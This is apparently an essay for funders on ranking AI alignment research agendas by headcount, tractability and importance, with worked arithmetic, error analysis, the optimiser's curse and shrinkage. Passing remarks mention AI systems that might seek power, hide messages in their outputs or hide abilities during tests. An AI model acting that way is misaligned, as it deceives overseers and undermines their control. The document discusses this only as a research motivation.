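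Having many staff doesn't guarantee a route either. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, and a year later Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic. Lindsey's reasons include the growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the worry that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. These reasons make other work more valuable, but they don't show that reverse engineering is impossible. A funder should lower T only for the part of such a shift that comes from disappointing results.

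### When a wrong count cancels out

An undercount doesn't always distort the estimate. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, even for problems where most progress comes from elsewhere. In its example, few institutes work directly on the causes of ageing, but a great deal of biomedical research helps indirectly. It argues that the solvability score corrects for the low count, because doubling direct effort will solve less of the problem if most of the useful work is indirect.

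The correction works if the funder uses the same count both times. Suppose an agenda has 10 direct researchers, and outsiders contribute as much as another 90 would. Its importance is 1,000 units, and doubling the total effort would solve 10% of the problem. Doubling only the direct researchers adds a tenth as much effort, so it should solve about 1%.

| What the funder does | R | T | Value of one more person |
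|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everyone and asks about doubling everyone | 100 | 10% | 1 unit |
| Counts direct staff and asks about doubling direct staff | 10 | 1% | 1 unit |
| Counts direct staff but uses the T for doubling everyone | 10 | 10% | 10 units |

In the second row, neglectedness is ten times as high as in the first and tractability is a tenth as high, so the undercount cancels out. In the third row, the undercount remains and makes the agenda look ten times better than it is. Giving every agenda the same default T has the same effect, because T can't then fall to offset a count that is too low.

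Mistakes about direct staff can cancel out in the same way. Suppose the funder believes an agenda has 5 people when it has 10. If an expert who knows the true number is asked about "a doubling", they will imagine 10 more people, and the funder will divide the expert's answer by 5 and get twice the right value. If the funder instead asks what 5 more people would achieve, dividing the answer by 5 gives the right value whatever the true headcount is. So the question should always state the number of people or dollars. In practice the mistakes often cancel only partly, which leaves the errors in R and T correlated.

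Agendas are especially prone to mismatched counts because they are solutions to a problem rather than problems themselves. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of climate change, which gets plenty of attention even though only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests. The post points out that neglectedness no longer fits neatly with importance and tractability when it is measured for solutions. If the count covers only an alignment agenda's own staff, T should be the share of the problem solved by doubling that staff. The share solved by doubling the whole alignment field would be far too high.

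### A low count as evidence

Researchers choose what to work on, so a low count is also evidence that an agenda is less promising. If all researchers shared the funder's goal, knew how promising each agenda was and could move freely, they would join the best agendas until adding one more person was equally valuable in every agenda. I × T ÷ R would then be equal for all agendas, and an agenda with one-thirtieth as many people would have one-thirtieth the I × T. Real fields are less efficient, but a funder who treats headcount as unrelated to promise assumes the opposite extreme.

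Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much difference this makes. In this invented example, half of all agendas have a workable route, and a doubling then solves 10% of the problem. The other half have none. The funder also guesses how often each kind ends up at each size:

| | About 5 people | About 150 people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agendas with a route that reach this size | 20% | 20% |
| Share of agendas without a route that reach this size | 60% | 5% |
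| Chance of a route, given the size | 25% | 80% |
| Expected T | 2.5% | 8% |
| Value of one more person (I = 1,000) | 5 units | 0.53 units |

Headcounts alone suggest that the small agenda has a 30-fold advantage. The correction reduces this to about 9-fold, so the small agenda is still the better choice. The funder should make this correction only once. If an expert gave an agenda a low T because capable people have avoided it, T already reflects that evidence.

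A low count can also have less obvious causes than a flawed idea. A commenter on Kwa's post looked into funding work on adapting to extreme heat but rejected it because there seemed to be no organisations to fund. An alignment agenda could have a similar problem if only a handful of people have the skills and none of them wants to run a team. In that case, $10 million might achieve little for several years, even if the idea is sound.

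The usual reply is that others may have bad reasons for staying away. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when they do, but thinks they often do because society is so inefficient at doing good. It considers differences in values a particularly important cause of neglect. If most people care little about future generations, for instance, they will leave good opportunities to help them untaken.

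That reply is weaker for agendas than for causes. Most alignment researchers who pass over heuristic explanations also want AI to be safe, so they are more likely to be judging whether the work will succeed. They may still have other bad reasons. O'Brien and colleagues worry that money and attention go to the most visible labs and the prevailing methods, crowding out better work that gets less publicity. They add that AI developers may gain from understating what their models can do, and so may invest too little in detecting abilities that models hide during tests. If so, a low count of this work at developers is poor evidence against the agenda. Academic incentives can have a similar effect. 80,000 Hours expects universities to neglect new fields and those that fall between two disciplines.

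How much a low count should lower T therefore depends on how many people have seriously considered the agenda. If hardly anyone has heard of it, the agenda would probably be small whether or not it had a workable route, so the chance of a route in the example stays near 50%. If five people remain after 50 tried it and left, 25% may be too high. The funder can ask some of those who left or decided not to join why they did so. An answer such as "the second step looks impossible" is a reason to lower T, while "there were no jobs" is a reason to consider funding some jobs.

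## Calculating a ranking: four agendas worked through

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives staff ranges for heuristic explanations, guaranteed-safe AI, sparse coding and reverse engineering. This example uses the geometric midpoints of those ranges, which are 3.2, 32, 71 and 141 people. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, so the resulting ranking doesn't assess the agendas' actual merits. Midpoints ignore the width of the ranges, and correcting for it would raise the largest ratio in the example from 45 to 56.

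### Step 1: equal importance and equally productive first researchers

Suppose that solving any of the four problems would do equal good, and that the first researcher on each solved an equal share of it. A very small addition of effort today is then worth R to the power −η, times a constant that is the same for all four agendas. Dividing every value by the one for reverse engineering removes the constant:

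| Agenda | R | Logarithmic (η = 1) | Square-root (η = 0.5) | Linear (η = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 3.2 | 45 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 32 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Sparse coding | 71 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Reverse engineering | 141 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agendas' other inputs are equal, any η above zero ranks them from smallest to largest, and changing η alters only the size of the gaps between them. Adding 0.1 to η multiplies the lead of heuristic explanations over reverse engineering by 1.46, but sparse coding's lead by only 1.07, because reverse engineering is only twice the size of sparse coding. A funder choosing between agendas of similar size can therefore spend little time on η.

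Returns can also diminish faster than logarithmically. The Effective Altruism Forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers someone dividing their thinking time between lines of inquiry. If the promise of those lines varies over many orders of magnitude, total progress approaches a ceiling, although it looks much like logarithmic progress for a long time. An η of 1.2 also produces a ceiling, and would raise the 45 to 96.

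Agendas whose first researchers were equally productive are not necessarily equally tractable. With square-root returns, T is 6.7 times as high for reverse engineering as for heuristic explanations, because a doubling adds 141 people to reverse engineering and three to heuristic explanations. A funder who believes that a doubling would solve 10% of every problem should use the logarithmic column for a small addition, whatever the true curve. The square-root column suits a funder who thinks the agendas started out equally productive and the larger ones have since slowed down, but by less than logarithmic returns predict.

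Different agendas may also need different curves. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the logarithmic rule predicts at the very start of a field, and possibly lower near its end. Using an η of 0.5 for heuristic explanations and 1 for reverse engineering raises the ratio from 45 to 80. This assumes that one more researcher was equally valuable on both agendas when each had one person. If one more researcher would instead be equally valuable when each had ten people, the ratio is 25. A funder who uses two different η values therefore has to state the size at which the curves meet, which cancels out when η is the same for both agendas.

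### Step 2: a tenfold advantage for the largest agenda

Reverse engineering may have attracted 141 people because it was more promising from the start. Suppose its importance times its first researcher's productivity is ten times the figure for heuristic explanations, and the other two agendas keep their original inputs. With logarithmic returns, reverse engineering rises from last place to second, but the marginal value of heuristic explanations is still 4.5 times as high. With square-root returns, reverse engineering comes first, and the marginal value of heuristic explanations is 0.67 times that of reverse engineering.

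The two agendas tie when the size ratio raised to the power η equals the advantage:

η = ln(10) ÷ ln(44.7) = 2.30 ÷ 3.80 = 0.61

The tie falls between the values that the evidence on returns suggests, about 0.5 for young fields and about 1 for mature ones, so that evidence doesn't settle the order. The funder would probably learn more by checking the factor of ten. Heuristic explanations leads on both curves if the true advantage is below 6.7, and reverse engineering leads on both if it is above 45, so the choice of curve affects the order only between those two figures.

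A factor of ten isn't extreme, since Kwa's range for tractability alone spans a factor of 100. The review's guesses about which deep alignment problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded give a rough check on importance. They list five problems for guaranteed-safe AI, three for sparse coding and two each for the others. Using these counts as importance and assuming equal productivity gives 45, 11, 3 and 1 with logarithmic returns and 6.7, 5.3, 2.1 and 1 with square-root returns. The order is the same as in step 1. This is weak evidence, because it treats every problem as equally important and any amount of help as equally useful. Still, the counts don't support a tenfold difference in importance between reverse engineering and heuristic explanations, so most of the advantage would have to come from productivity.

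One reason to estimate importance and productivity together is that the split between them depends on where people draw the problem's boundary. A commenter on Kwa's post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, suspected that people tend to define problems so that most of the work remains undone. A narrower definition lowers importance and raises tractability in proportion, so their product stays the same.

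The other reason is that importance and productivity may be correlated. The review classifies heuristic explanations, guaranteed-safe AI and reverse engineering as aimed at the worst case, in which AI systems might, for example, seek power and hide messages in their outputs. Such an agenda could matter most when it is hardest to make work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the agenda's importance is 1,000 units and a doubling of effort solves 2% of the problem. If it is easy, its importance is 100 units and a doubling solves 20%. A doubling is worth 20 units in both cases. Multiplying the average importance (550) by the average share solved (11%) gives about 60 units, about three times the correct value.

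If returns are logarithmic, a funder can estimate an agenda's productivity from its record instead of assuming it. In Cotton-Barratt's example of medical research, if total resources grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase adds about 0.6 months. A doubling takes about 23 such increases, so it would add about 14 months. For an agenda, the funder could divide the share of the problem solved last year by the logarithm of the factor by which total effort grew. If the total grew by 20% and researchers solved 2% of the problem, a doubling should solve 0.02 × ln(2) ÷ ln(1.2), or 7.6%. This method is difficult to apply because the funder must decide what counts as 2% of an alignment problem.

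### Step 3: a grant for five researchers

The marginal values so far are for a very small addition of research effort. Adding five researchers would more than double the staff on heuristic explanations, so the fifth would add much less than the first.

With logarithmic returns, total progress is proportional to ln(R) plus a constant. Subtracting progress without the grant from progress with it removes the constant and leaves ln(R + 5) − ln(R), which equals ln(1 + 5/R). For n researchers, the value of the grant is proportional to

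I × T × ln(1 + n/R)

For other curves, the equivalent of the logarithm is ((R + n)^(1−η) − R^(1−η)) ÷ (1 − η), multiplied by importance and the first researcher's productivity. With equal inputs, a grant for five gives:

| Agenda | Increase in staff | ln(1 + 5/R) | Relative value, logarithmic | Relative value, square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 158% | 0.948 | 27 | 5.2 |
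| Guaranteed-safe AI | 16% | 0.147 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Sparse coding | 7.1% | 0.068 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Reverse engineering | 3.5% | 0.035 | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the smallest and largest agendas falls from 45 to 27 with logarithmic returns. Almost all of the change comes from heuristic explanations, where multiplying the marginal value by five would overstate the grant's value by 67%, compared with 2% for reverse engineering.

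Larger grants narrow the gap further, from 39 for a single researcher to 15 for 20 researchers and 9.3 for 50. With logarithmic returns and the tenfold advantage for reverse engineering from step 2, a grant for five researchers is worth 2.7 times as much on heuristic explanations as on reverse engineering. The two agendas tie at about 44 researchers, and a larger grant is worth more on reverse engineering if all of it has to go to one agenda. The grant for five also raises the value of η at which the agendas tie from 0.61 to 0.70.

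The formula assumes that the funder can find five people as capable as the present staff. This is most doubtful for the smallest agenda, where the newcomers would outnumber the researchers training them. If heuristic explanations could absorb only two of the five, while reverse engineering could absorb all of them, the gap would fall from 27 to 14.

### Step 4: conversion to points

A ratio converts to points on the 80,000 Hours scale as 2 × log₁₀(ratio). The 45 from step 1 is 3.3 points, slightly above the 3 of a close call but short of the 4 that 80,000 Hours asks for. The grant's 27 is 2.9 points. With logarithmic returns and equal inputs, reaching 4 points takes at least a hundredfold difference in headcount. With square-root returns, it takes a 10,000-fold difference, which no pair of alignment agendas could have.

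80,000 Hours also doubts the very large gaps in its own scores, some of which imply that one problem is 10,000 times as effective to work on as another. One reason is that an extreme score may reflect an unnoticed mistake. Another is that work on a problem that doesn't look pressing can prove useful in unexpected ways, which limits how far behind that problem can be. Both reasons apply to the 45, which depends heavily on whether three people or six work on heuristic explanations.

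A researcher's personal fit could offset most of this gap. 80,000 Hours adds up to 4 points for fit, with 2 for a reasonable fit and 4 for someone who could become a world leader in the area. For a researcher who is a reasonable fit for heuristic explanations and exceptional at reverse engineering, the single-researcher lead of 3.2 points (a ratio of 39) falls by 2 points to 1.2. This adjustment has the same effect as giving reverse engineering the tenfold advantage in step 2.

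### Results and inputs to replace

The table shows the value of heuristic explanations divided by that of reverse engineering, with the difference in points in brackets. A ratio below 1 means reverse engineering has the higher value.

| What the funder adds and assumes | Logarithmic | Square-root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very small addition, equal inputs | 45 (3.3) | 6.7 (1.7) | 1 (0) |
| A very small addition, tenfold advantage for reverse engineering | 4.5 (1.3) | 0.67 (−0.3) | 0.1 (−2.0) |
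| Five researchers, equal inputs | 27 (2.9) | 5.2 (1.4) | 1 (0) |
| Five researchers, tenfold advantage for reverse engineering | 2.7 (0.9) | 0.52 (−0.6) | 0.1 (−2.0) |

Anyone using the method for a real decision should replace these inputs:

- The headcounts, which date from 2025. Raising all four by 20%, about a year's growth according to the review's *Methodology* page, leaves the ratios for a very small addition unchanged and moves the grant's 27 to 29.
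- The boundaries between agendas. If sparse coding and reverse engineering are one agenda of 212 people, the 27 becomes 41 when the merged agenda gets the importance of one entry, and 20 when it gets the importance of both.
- What R measures. If effort to date or the expected total by a deadline fits the decision better than current staff, the grant has to be in the same unit. Five researchers for two years are ten person-years.
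- The ratio of importance times productivity between each pair of agendas, which was 1 in step 1 and 10 in step 2.
- The exponent η, along with the size at which the curves meet if it differs between agendas.
- The number of people each agenda could actually hire with the money, which may be smaller than the number the grant would pay for.

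## How errors in the counts change the ranking

The four-agenda ranking treated every input as exact. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the effect of an error in each input can be read off separately:

ln(marginal value) = ln I + ln k − η ln R

The productivity constant k sets how much the first researcher on an agenda achieves. With logarithmic returns, k is proportional to T. An error in I or k changes the estimate by the same factor, while the effect of an error in R grows with η. If a funder counts only a third of the people on an agenda, the estimated marginal value will be 3 times too high with logarithmic returns, 1.7 times too high with square-root returns, and unaffected with linear returns.

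### Errors that move every count together

If a funder misses half of the people on every agenda, then with logarithmic returns every estimated marginal value doubles and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if the funder undercounts only one agenda. For example, if they find its 20 researchers at universities and non-profits but miss its 80 at AI developers, their estimate of its marginal value is five times too high. With equal importance and productivity, it would rank above a correctly counted agenda with 30 people, although one more person is worth 3.3 times as much on the 30-person agenda.

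Most errors are a mixture of the two kinds. Each log error can be split into a part that all agendas share and a remainder, and only the remainder can reorder them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* probably contains both. If its total is 50–100% too low, as one commenter inferred, and the missing people are spread across agendas like the counted ones, the error is shared. A possible undercount of developers' staff matters more for the ranking. McAleese counted teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that developers could also have many people who sometimes contribute. Those people presumably add more to the agendas that developers favour than to agent foundations. Plain mistakes also affect agendas unevenly. For example, the list included Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, until a commenter pointed it out.

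The effect of missing staff depends on which agendas they work on. Mentat reports that Olson's rough count of safety staff at OpenAI is 185 higher than McAleese's. If those 185 were spread across all agendas in proportion to size, every count would rise by a factor of 1.3. If they all worked on one agenda that the funder had counted at 20 people, that agenda's count would rise tenfold.

A shared error still matters when the funder compares alignment with something else, because it changes every agenda's absolute value. It also slightly changes how the agendas compare for large grants, as it did in the worked example when all four counts were raised by 20%.

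### The chance of putting two agendas in the wrong order

Suppose one agenda's marginal value is truly higher than another's by a log gap of Δ, so a twofold gap has Δ = ln 2 = 0.69. Suppose also that each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped log error with standard deviation σ. The variances of the two errors add up, so the gap between the estimates has an error of σ√2. The funder gets the order wrong when that error is negative and larger than Δ. The chance of this is

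chance of the wrong order = Φ(−Δ ÷ (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For σ = 0.70, the figure worked out earlier for a tenfold range such as 10–100, σ√2 is 0.99. With logarithmic returns and errors only in the counts, the chance is 24% for a true gap of 2 and 1% for a true gap of 10.

The funder sees only the estimated gap, not the true one. If they had no prior idea of either agenda's size, the same formula gives the chance that the estimates rank the two agendas in the wrong order. When two 90% ranges have the same ratio of upper to lower bound and just touch, as 50–100 and 100–200 do, that chance is 1%. The review's ranges for control (5–50) and guaranteed-safe AI (10–100) overlap, and the chance is 24%.

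These figures assume independent errors. Two counts made in the same way will share some of their error, which cancels in the comparison. If the errors have correlation r, the formula's σ√2 becomes σ√(2(1 − r)). A correlation of 0.5 lowers the 24% to 16%.

If the agendas differ only in headcount and the counts are the only source of error, η doesn't affect these chances, because it scales the gap and the error equally. It does affect them when importance and productivity are also uncertain. With errors of 0.70 in all three inputs, two agendas with a tenfold difference in headcount are ranked in the wrong order 9% of the time with logarithmic returns and 22% of the time with square-root returns.

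### What better counts would be worth

The next table uses logarithmic returns and errors of 0.70 in each uncertain input.

| True gap in marginal value | Wrong order: errors in counts only | Wrong order: errors in counts, importance and tractability | Wrong order: perfect counts, other errors unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 24% | 34% | 31% |
| 5 times | 5% | 17% | 13% |
| 10 times | 1% | 9% | 5% |

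For a twofold gap, perfect counts would reduce the chance of a mistake only from 34% to 31%, because the counts contribute a third of the variance and removing that third narrows the spread of the errors by only 18%. Perfect knowledge of importance and tractability, with the counts unchanged, would reduce the chance of a mistake to 24%.

A small improvement can still be worth having. If the better agenda yields 2 units and the other 1, the funder expects 1.66 units with errors in every input and 1.69 with perfect counts, a gain of 2%. If the better agenda yields ten times as much as the other, the gain is 4%. On a grant of $1 million, perfect counts would be worth about as much as another $20,000 to $40,000. An afternoon spent listing names costs far less, although it won't make the counts perfect.

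Better counts would matter more if the other inputs were more reliable, as they could be when two agendas serve the same goal and use similar methods, since any misjudgement of the goal then affects both. If σ is 0.3 for importance, 0.3 for tractability and 0.70 for the counts, perfect counts would cut the chance of misranking two agendas whose true values differ by a factor of two from 27% to 12%. Better counts would also matter more if the existing ones were very poor. If the review's tenfold ranges have only an even chance of containing the truth, σ for the counts is 1.71, and perfect counts would cut the chance of misranking from 40% to 31%.

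### The optimiser's curse

A funder choosing from a long list of agendas picks the one with the highest estimate, and an agenda is more likely to have the highest estimate if the error is in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option should therefore turn out worse than estimated on average, even if every estimate on the list is unbiased.

The optimizer's curse is easiest to see when all the options are equally good. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation in which the highest of three estimates is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the highest of 30 by about two. For 20 options the figure is 1.87. If 20 equally good agendas have logarithmic returns and the errors in their log counts have a standard deviation of 0.70, the apparent best is overestimated by an average of 1.87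 × 0.70 = 1.31 on the log scale, or a factor of about 3.7. Adding equal errors in importance and tractability raises the factor to nearly ten.

If all 20 agendas had 20 people each, the top-ranked one would typically be the one where the funder had found only five or six. Sorting by neglectedness therefore tends to put the worst undercounts first, where a funder is most likely to act on them.

Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders still made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. Adding agendas to a ranking, like adding bidders to an auction, tends to increase how much the winner is overestimated.

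True differences between the options weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment, in the same units | The same for agendas with σ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
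| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 1.8 times too high |
| 1 (a factor of 2) | 73% | 0.54 | 1.5 times too high |
| 2 (a factor of 4) | 92% | 0.21 | 1.2 times too high |

The first three columns are theirs, and the last expresses the disappointment as a multiple. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave only 0.22 and 0.05 for the second and third rows, so anyone using those figures would underestimate the curse.

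*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, stresses that an optimiser may be deciding as well as possible and still be too optimistic about the result. If the estimates for all agendas are equally uncertain, the top-ranked agenda is still the best bet, but the funder should expect less from it than the estimate suggests.

The option with the highest estimate may not be the best one when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

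Agenda counts also vary in accuracy. Suppose 20 agendas are equally good, and the funder has counted ten of them well (σ = 0.21) and ten badly (σ = 0.70). The agenda that ranks first will be one of the badly counted ten about 97% of the time. Heuristic explanations, control and guaranteed-safe AI all have ranges that wide, so a high rank is weaker evidence of value for any of them than it would be for sparse coding.

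### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before ranking the options. If agendas usually have a few dozen people and a rough count finds three, the true number is probably above three. For bell-shaped errors on the log scale, the combination is a weighted average:

shrunk ln R = m + w × (ln R − m), with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

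Here m is the average log count across comparable agendas, and τ is the standard deviation the log counts would have if they contained no errors. A noisier count has a smaller weight w, so it moves further towards the average.

With τ = 1.3 and σ = 0.70, w is 1.69 ÷ 2.18, or 0.78. An apparent tenfold gap in headcount shrinks to 10^0.78, or about sixfold. If all agendas were really the same size, τ would be zero, and every count would shrink to the same number.

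The funder can't observe τ directly, because the spread of the counts includes their errors, but can estimate τ² by subtracting the average error variance from the variance of the log counts. For the five agendas whose ranges were converted to medians earlier, the log medians have a variance of 2.14 and the average error variance is 0.31. The difference is 1.83, so τ is about 1.35. The sample is small and not random, but 1.3 seems a reasonable working figure.

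The average of those five log medians corresponds to 27 people. Shrinking the estimates towards that average raises the one for heuristic explanations from 3.2 people to 5.1 and lowers the one for reverse engineering from 141 to 136, so the ratio between them falls from 45 to 26. The new estimate for heuristic explanations is also closer to the four or five people that other sources name.

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when every count has the same σ, but it can when the σ values differ. Suppose a funder has counted three people on one agenda from an unreliable range (σ = 1.71) and five on another from a good list (σ = 0.21). Using the formula for the average of 1/R without shrinkage, the funder would divide by 0.7 people for the first agenda. After shrinkage with τ = 1.3, the same formula gives 7.2 for the first and 5.1 for the second, so the second agenda moves ahead. This is the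 strongest reason not to use the average of 1/R without shrinkage when a range is very wide.

The choice of average takes some judgement. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* found the remedy unsatisfying because it isn't obvious which prior to use. Theoretical agendas may generally be smaller than experimental ones, for example, in which case it would be wrong to pull the estimate for heuristic explanations towards the size of a typical interpretability agenda. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) takes its prior from the data and uses a separate shrinkage factor for each option. It covers A/B tests, in which companies compare versions of a product by randomly assigning users to them. A company may have thousands of these tests to learn from, but a funder has a few dozen agendas at most.

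The funder should also avoid shrinking the estimate toward the typical agenda size twice. If whoever wrote "1–10" had already considered how big such agendas usually are, the range needs no further adjustment. It does need adjusting if they only recorded what a quick search turned up, which seems more likely given that the review spent two hours on each entry.

Another way to deal with the curse is to make two independent estimates for each option, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) discusses. The funder can rank the agendas by the first set of counts and then value the winner using the second. Selection doesn't bias the second estimate because that estimate played no part in the ranking. The two people counting must use different sources, because two readings of the same team page share most of their errors.

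*Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction for the winner's curse depends on the aim, such as valuing the selected option accurately or minimising regret. A funder who only needs to choose between agendas with equally reliable counts can use the raw ranking, but one who will also promise a board a certain amount of progress needs the shrunk figure.

### Correlated factors and misleading averages

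The calculations above treat errors in importance, productivity and headcount as independent. The worked example showed that multiplying averages overestimates an agenda's value when the agenda matters most where it is hardest to make work. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, points out that multiplying averages underestimates the value when two factors tend to be high together.

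The size of the error depends on how widely the factors vary. In the worked example the answer was about three times too high, but *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) gives a more extreme case. Somebody flips a coin to decide which of two puzzles goes into a box. One pays $1,000 and is almost impossible (under a 0.1% chance of success), and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about a half) gives an expected reward of about $250, but the true figure is less than $1.

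In such cases the funder should list the scenarios, multiply the factors within each one, and average the results. Logarithmic scores should likewise be converted to values before averaging. St Jules considers a cause with a 10% chance of being worth 1 billion units and a 90% chance of being worth 1 million. On a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, averaging the two scores gives 12.6 points. The expected value is about 101 million units, or 16.0 points, so averaging the scores understates it by a factor of about 50.

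A single guess at a problem's difficulty can overstate or understate the value of a grant. Suppose others will put 95 person-years into an agenda, the funder could add 10, and the best guess is that the problem needs 100. Taken literally, this means the grant would turn certain failure into certain success. But if the problem could need anything from 10 to 1,000 person-years, with every doubling equally likely, the grant raises the chance of success by only about 2 percentage points. Cotton-Barratt replied to finm that the opposite mistake is also possible. With a best guess of 200, the grant would appear to have no value, though it would still raise the chance of success by the same 2 points.

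The estimator's errors can be correlated even when the factors aren't. In the comments on St Jules's post, one reader thought this plausible because of the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every specific judgement (the reader later became less sure of the comment as a whole). An expert who admires an agenda may overrate both its importance and its tractability. If those two errors have a correlation of 0.5 and all three inputs have errors of 0.70, the chance of ranking two agendas in the wrong order rises from 34% to 36% when they differ twofold, and from 9% to 12% when they differ tenfold. Errors in tractability and headcount can also offset each other, as in the earlier example where the expert and the funder have different doublings in mind. A correlation of 0.5 between those two errors would lower the 34% to 31%, the same reduction that perfect counts would give.

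Ratios need similar care. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a $10,000 programme that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. On average it saves 100, for $100 per life. Averaging the cost per life over the three outcomes gives about $3,400, mostly because the worst outcome costs $10,000 per life. The author originally concluded that one should divide average cost by average effect, but commenters showed that this fails when the cost is uncertain. Suppose saving one life is equally likely to cost $10, $1,000 or $1,990. A donor who will spend a fixed sum whatever the price should average lives per dollar, which gives one life for about $30. The average cost of $1,000 per life applies only to a donor who promises to save one life whatever it costs.

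A research funder usually has a fixed sum, so it makes sense to average progress per dollar. Averaging the ratio of one agenda's value to another's is misleading. If two identical agendas have errors of 0.70 in their counts, the average ratio of the first to the second is 1.6, and so is the average ratio of the second to the first, so each would appear better than the other. Averaging each agenda's value first and then dividing gives the correct ratio of 1.

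### A simulation of the whole ranking

With more than two agendas, several kinds of error and some correlations, it is easier to simulate the ranking than to look for a formula. A spreadsheet is enough:

1. For each agenda, enter a central value and a log error for I, k and R. Use shrunk counts. The error that remains after shrinkage is σ√w, which for σ = 0.70 and w = 0.78 is 0.62.
2. Draw a random log error for each input from a bell curve. Where agendas share an error, such as a misjudgement of their common goal, draw it once and apply it to all of them. Where two factors depend on the same unknown, such as how hard alignment is, draw that first.
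3. Calculate I × k × R^(−η) for every agenda, or the value of the whole grant if it is large compared with the smallest agenda. Draw η as well if it is uncertain.
4. Record which agenda comes first, along with every agenda's value.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. Report each agenda's average value and the share of runs in which it ranks first.

The table below shows how likely each of the four agendas from the worked example is to rank first for a very small addition of effort. It uses the shrunk counts (5.1, 31, 69 and 136 people) and independent errors of 0.70 in importance and productivity. The figures come from numerical integration, and 10,000 simulated runs should match them to within about a percentage point.

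| Agenda | Logarithmic returns, equal central values | Logarithmic returns, tenfold advantage for reverse engineering | Square-root returns, tenfold advantage for reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations | 83% | 67% | 28% |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Sparse coding | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Reverse engineering | 1% | 23% | 61% |

In the first column, heuristic explanations has 26 times the central value of reverse engineering, but there is still a one-in-six chance that some other agenda is best. Guaranteed-safe AI accounts for most of that chance, though its central value is only a sixth that of heuristic explanations. In the other two columns, which agenda is most likely to be best depends on the choice of curve, and no improvement in the headcounts would settle it.

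An agenda's chance of ranking first can't replace its average value. Suppose one agenda is certain to be worth 10 units, while another has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. The second ranks first only 20% of the time, but its average value is 20 units, twice that of the first. Health economists report both measures. A commenter on *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* describes their usual chart, which shows the probability that the option with the highest expected net benefit really is the most cost-effective.

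The same runs can show the value of better information. In each run, the funder subtracts the value of the agenda with the highest average across all runs from the value of the agenda that came first in that run. The average of these differences is the most that perfect information could add per unit of effort. To find how much of that gain perfect counts could provide, the funder can fix one set of drawn counts, average over the other errors and note which agenda is best. The funder then repeats this for many sets of counts. If the same agenda is nearly always best, further counting is unlikely to change the decision.

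## From a ranking to a funding decision

A ranking by marginal value shows where one more researcher would do the most good. Adding that researcher lowers the agenda's marginal value, so a funder who can pay for 50 people still has to decide how to divide them. The ranking also assumes that every agenda has people to hire, that other funders won't react, and that one agenda's success doesn't affect the value of another's.

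### The ideal split

If a fixed number of researchers were divided among the agendas from scratch, the best division would give every agenda the same marginal value. Otherwise, moving a person from an agenda with a lower marginal value to one with a higher marginal value would do some good. With logarithmic returns, marginal value is I × T ÷ R, so R must be proportional to I × T. An agenda whose importance times tractability is twice another's should have twice as many people.

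For other curves, marginal value is I × k × R^(−η), where k is the first researcher's productivity. Setting it equal across agendas gives

ideal R ∝ (I × k)^(1/η)

With square-root returns, the power is 2, so an agenda with twice the product should have four times the people. As η falls towards zero, nearly everyone should work on the best agenda.

An agenda's marginal value is proportional to its ideal share divided by its actual share, raised to the power η. Ranking agendas by marginal value therefore ranks them by how far, proportionally, they fall short of their ideal shares. An agenda with 2% of the field's researchers is underfunded only if its ideal share is above 2%.

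Take three invented agendas with logarithmic returns. I × T is 100 for A, 100 for B and 200 for C, so their ideal shares are 25%, 25% and 50%. They have 5, 20 and 75 people, which gives marginal values of 20, 5 and 2.7. Sending each new researcher to the agenda with the highest marginal value produces this sequence:

| New researchers so far | A | B | C | Where the next ones go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
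| 0 | 5 | 20 | 75 | All to A |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | 75 | A and B equally |
| 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 | A, B and C in the ratio 1:1:2 |
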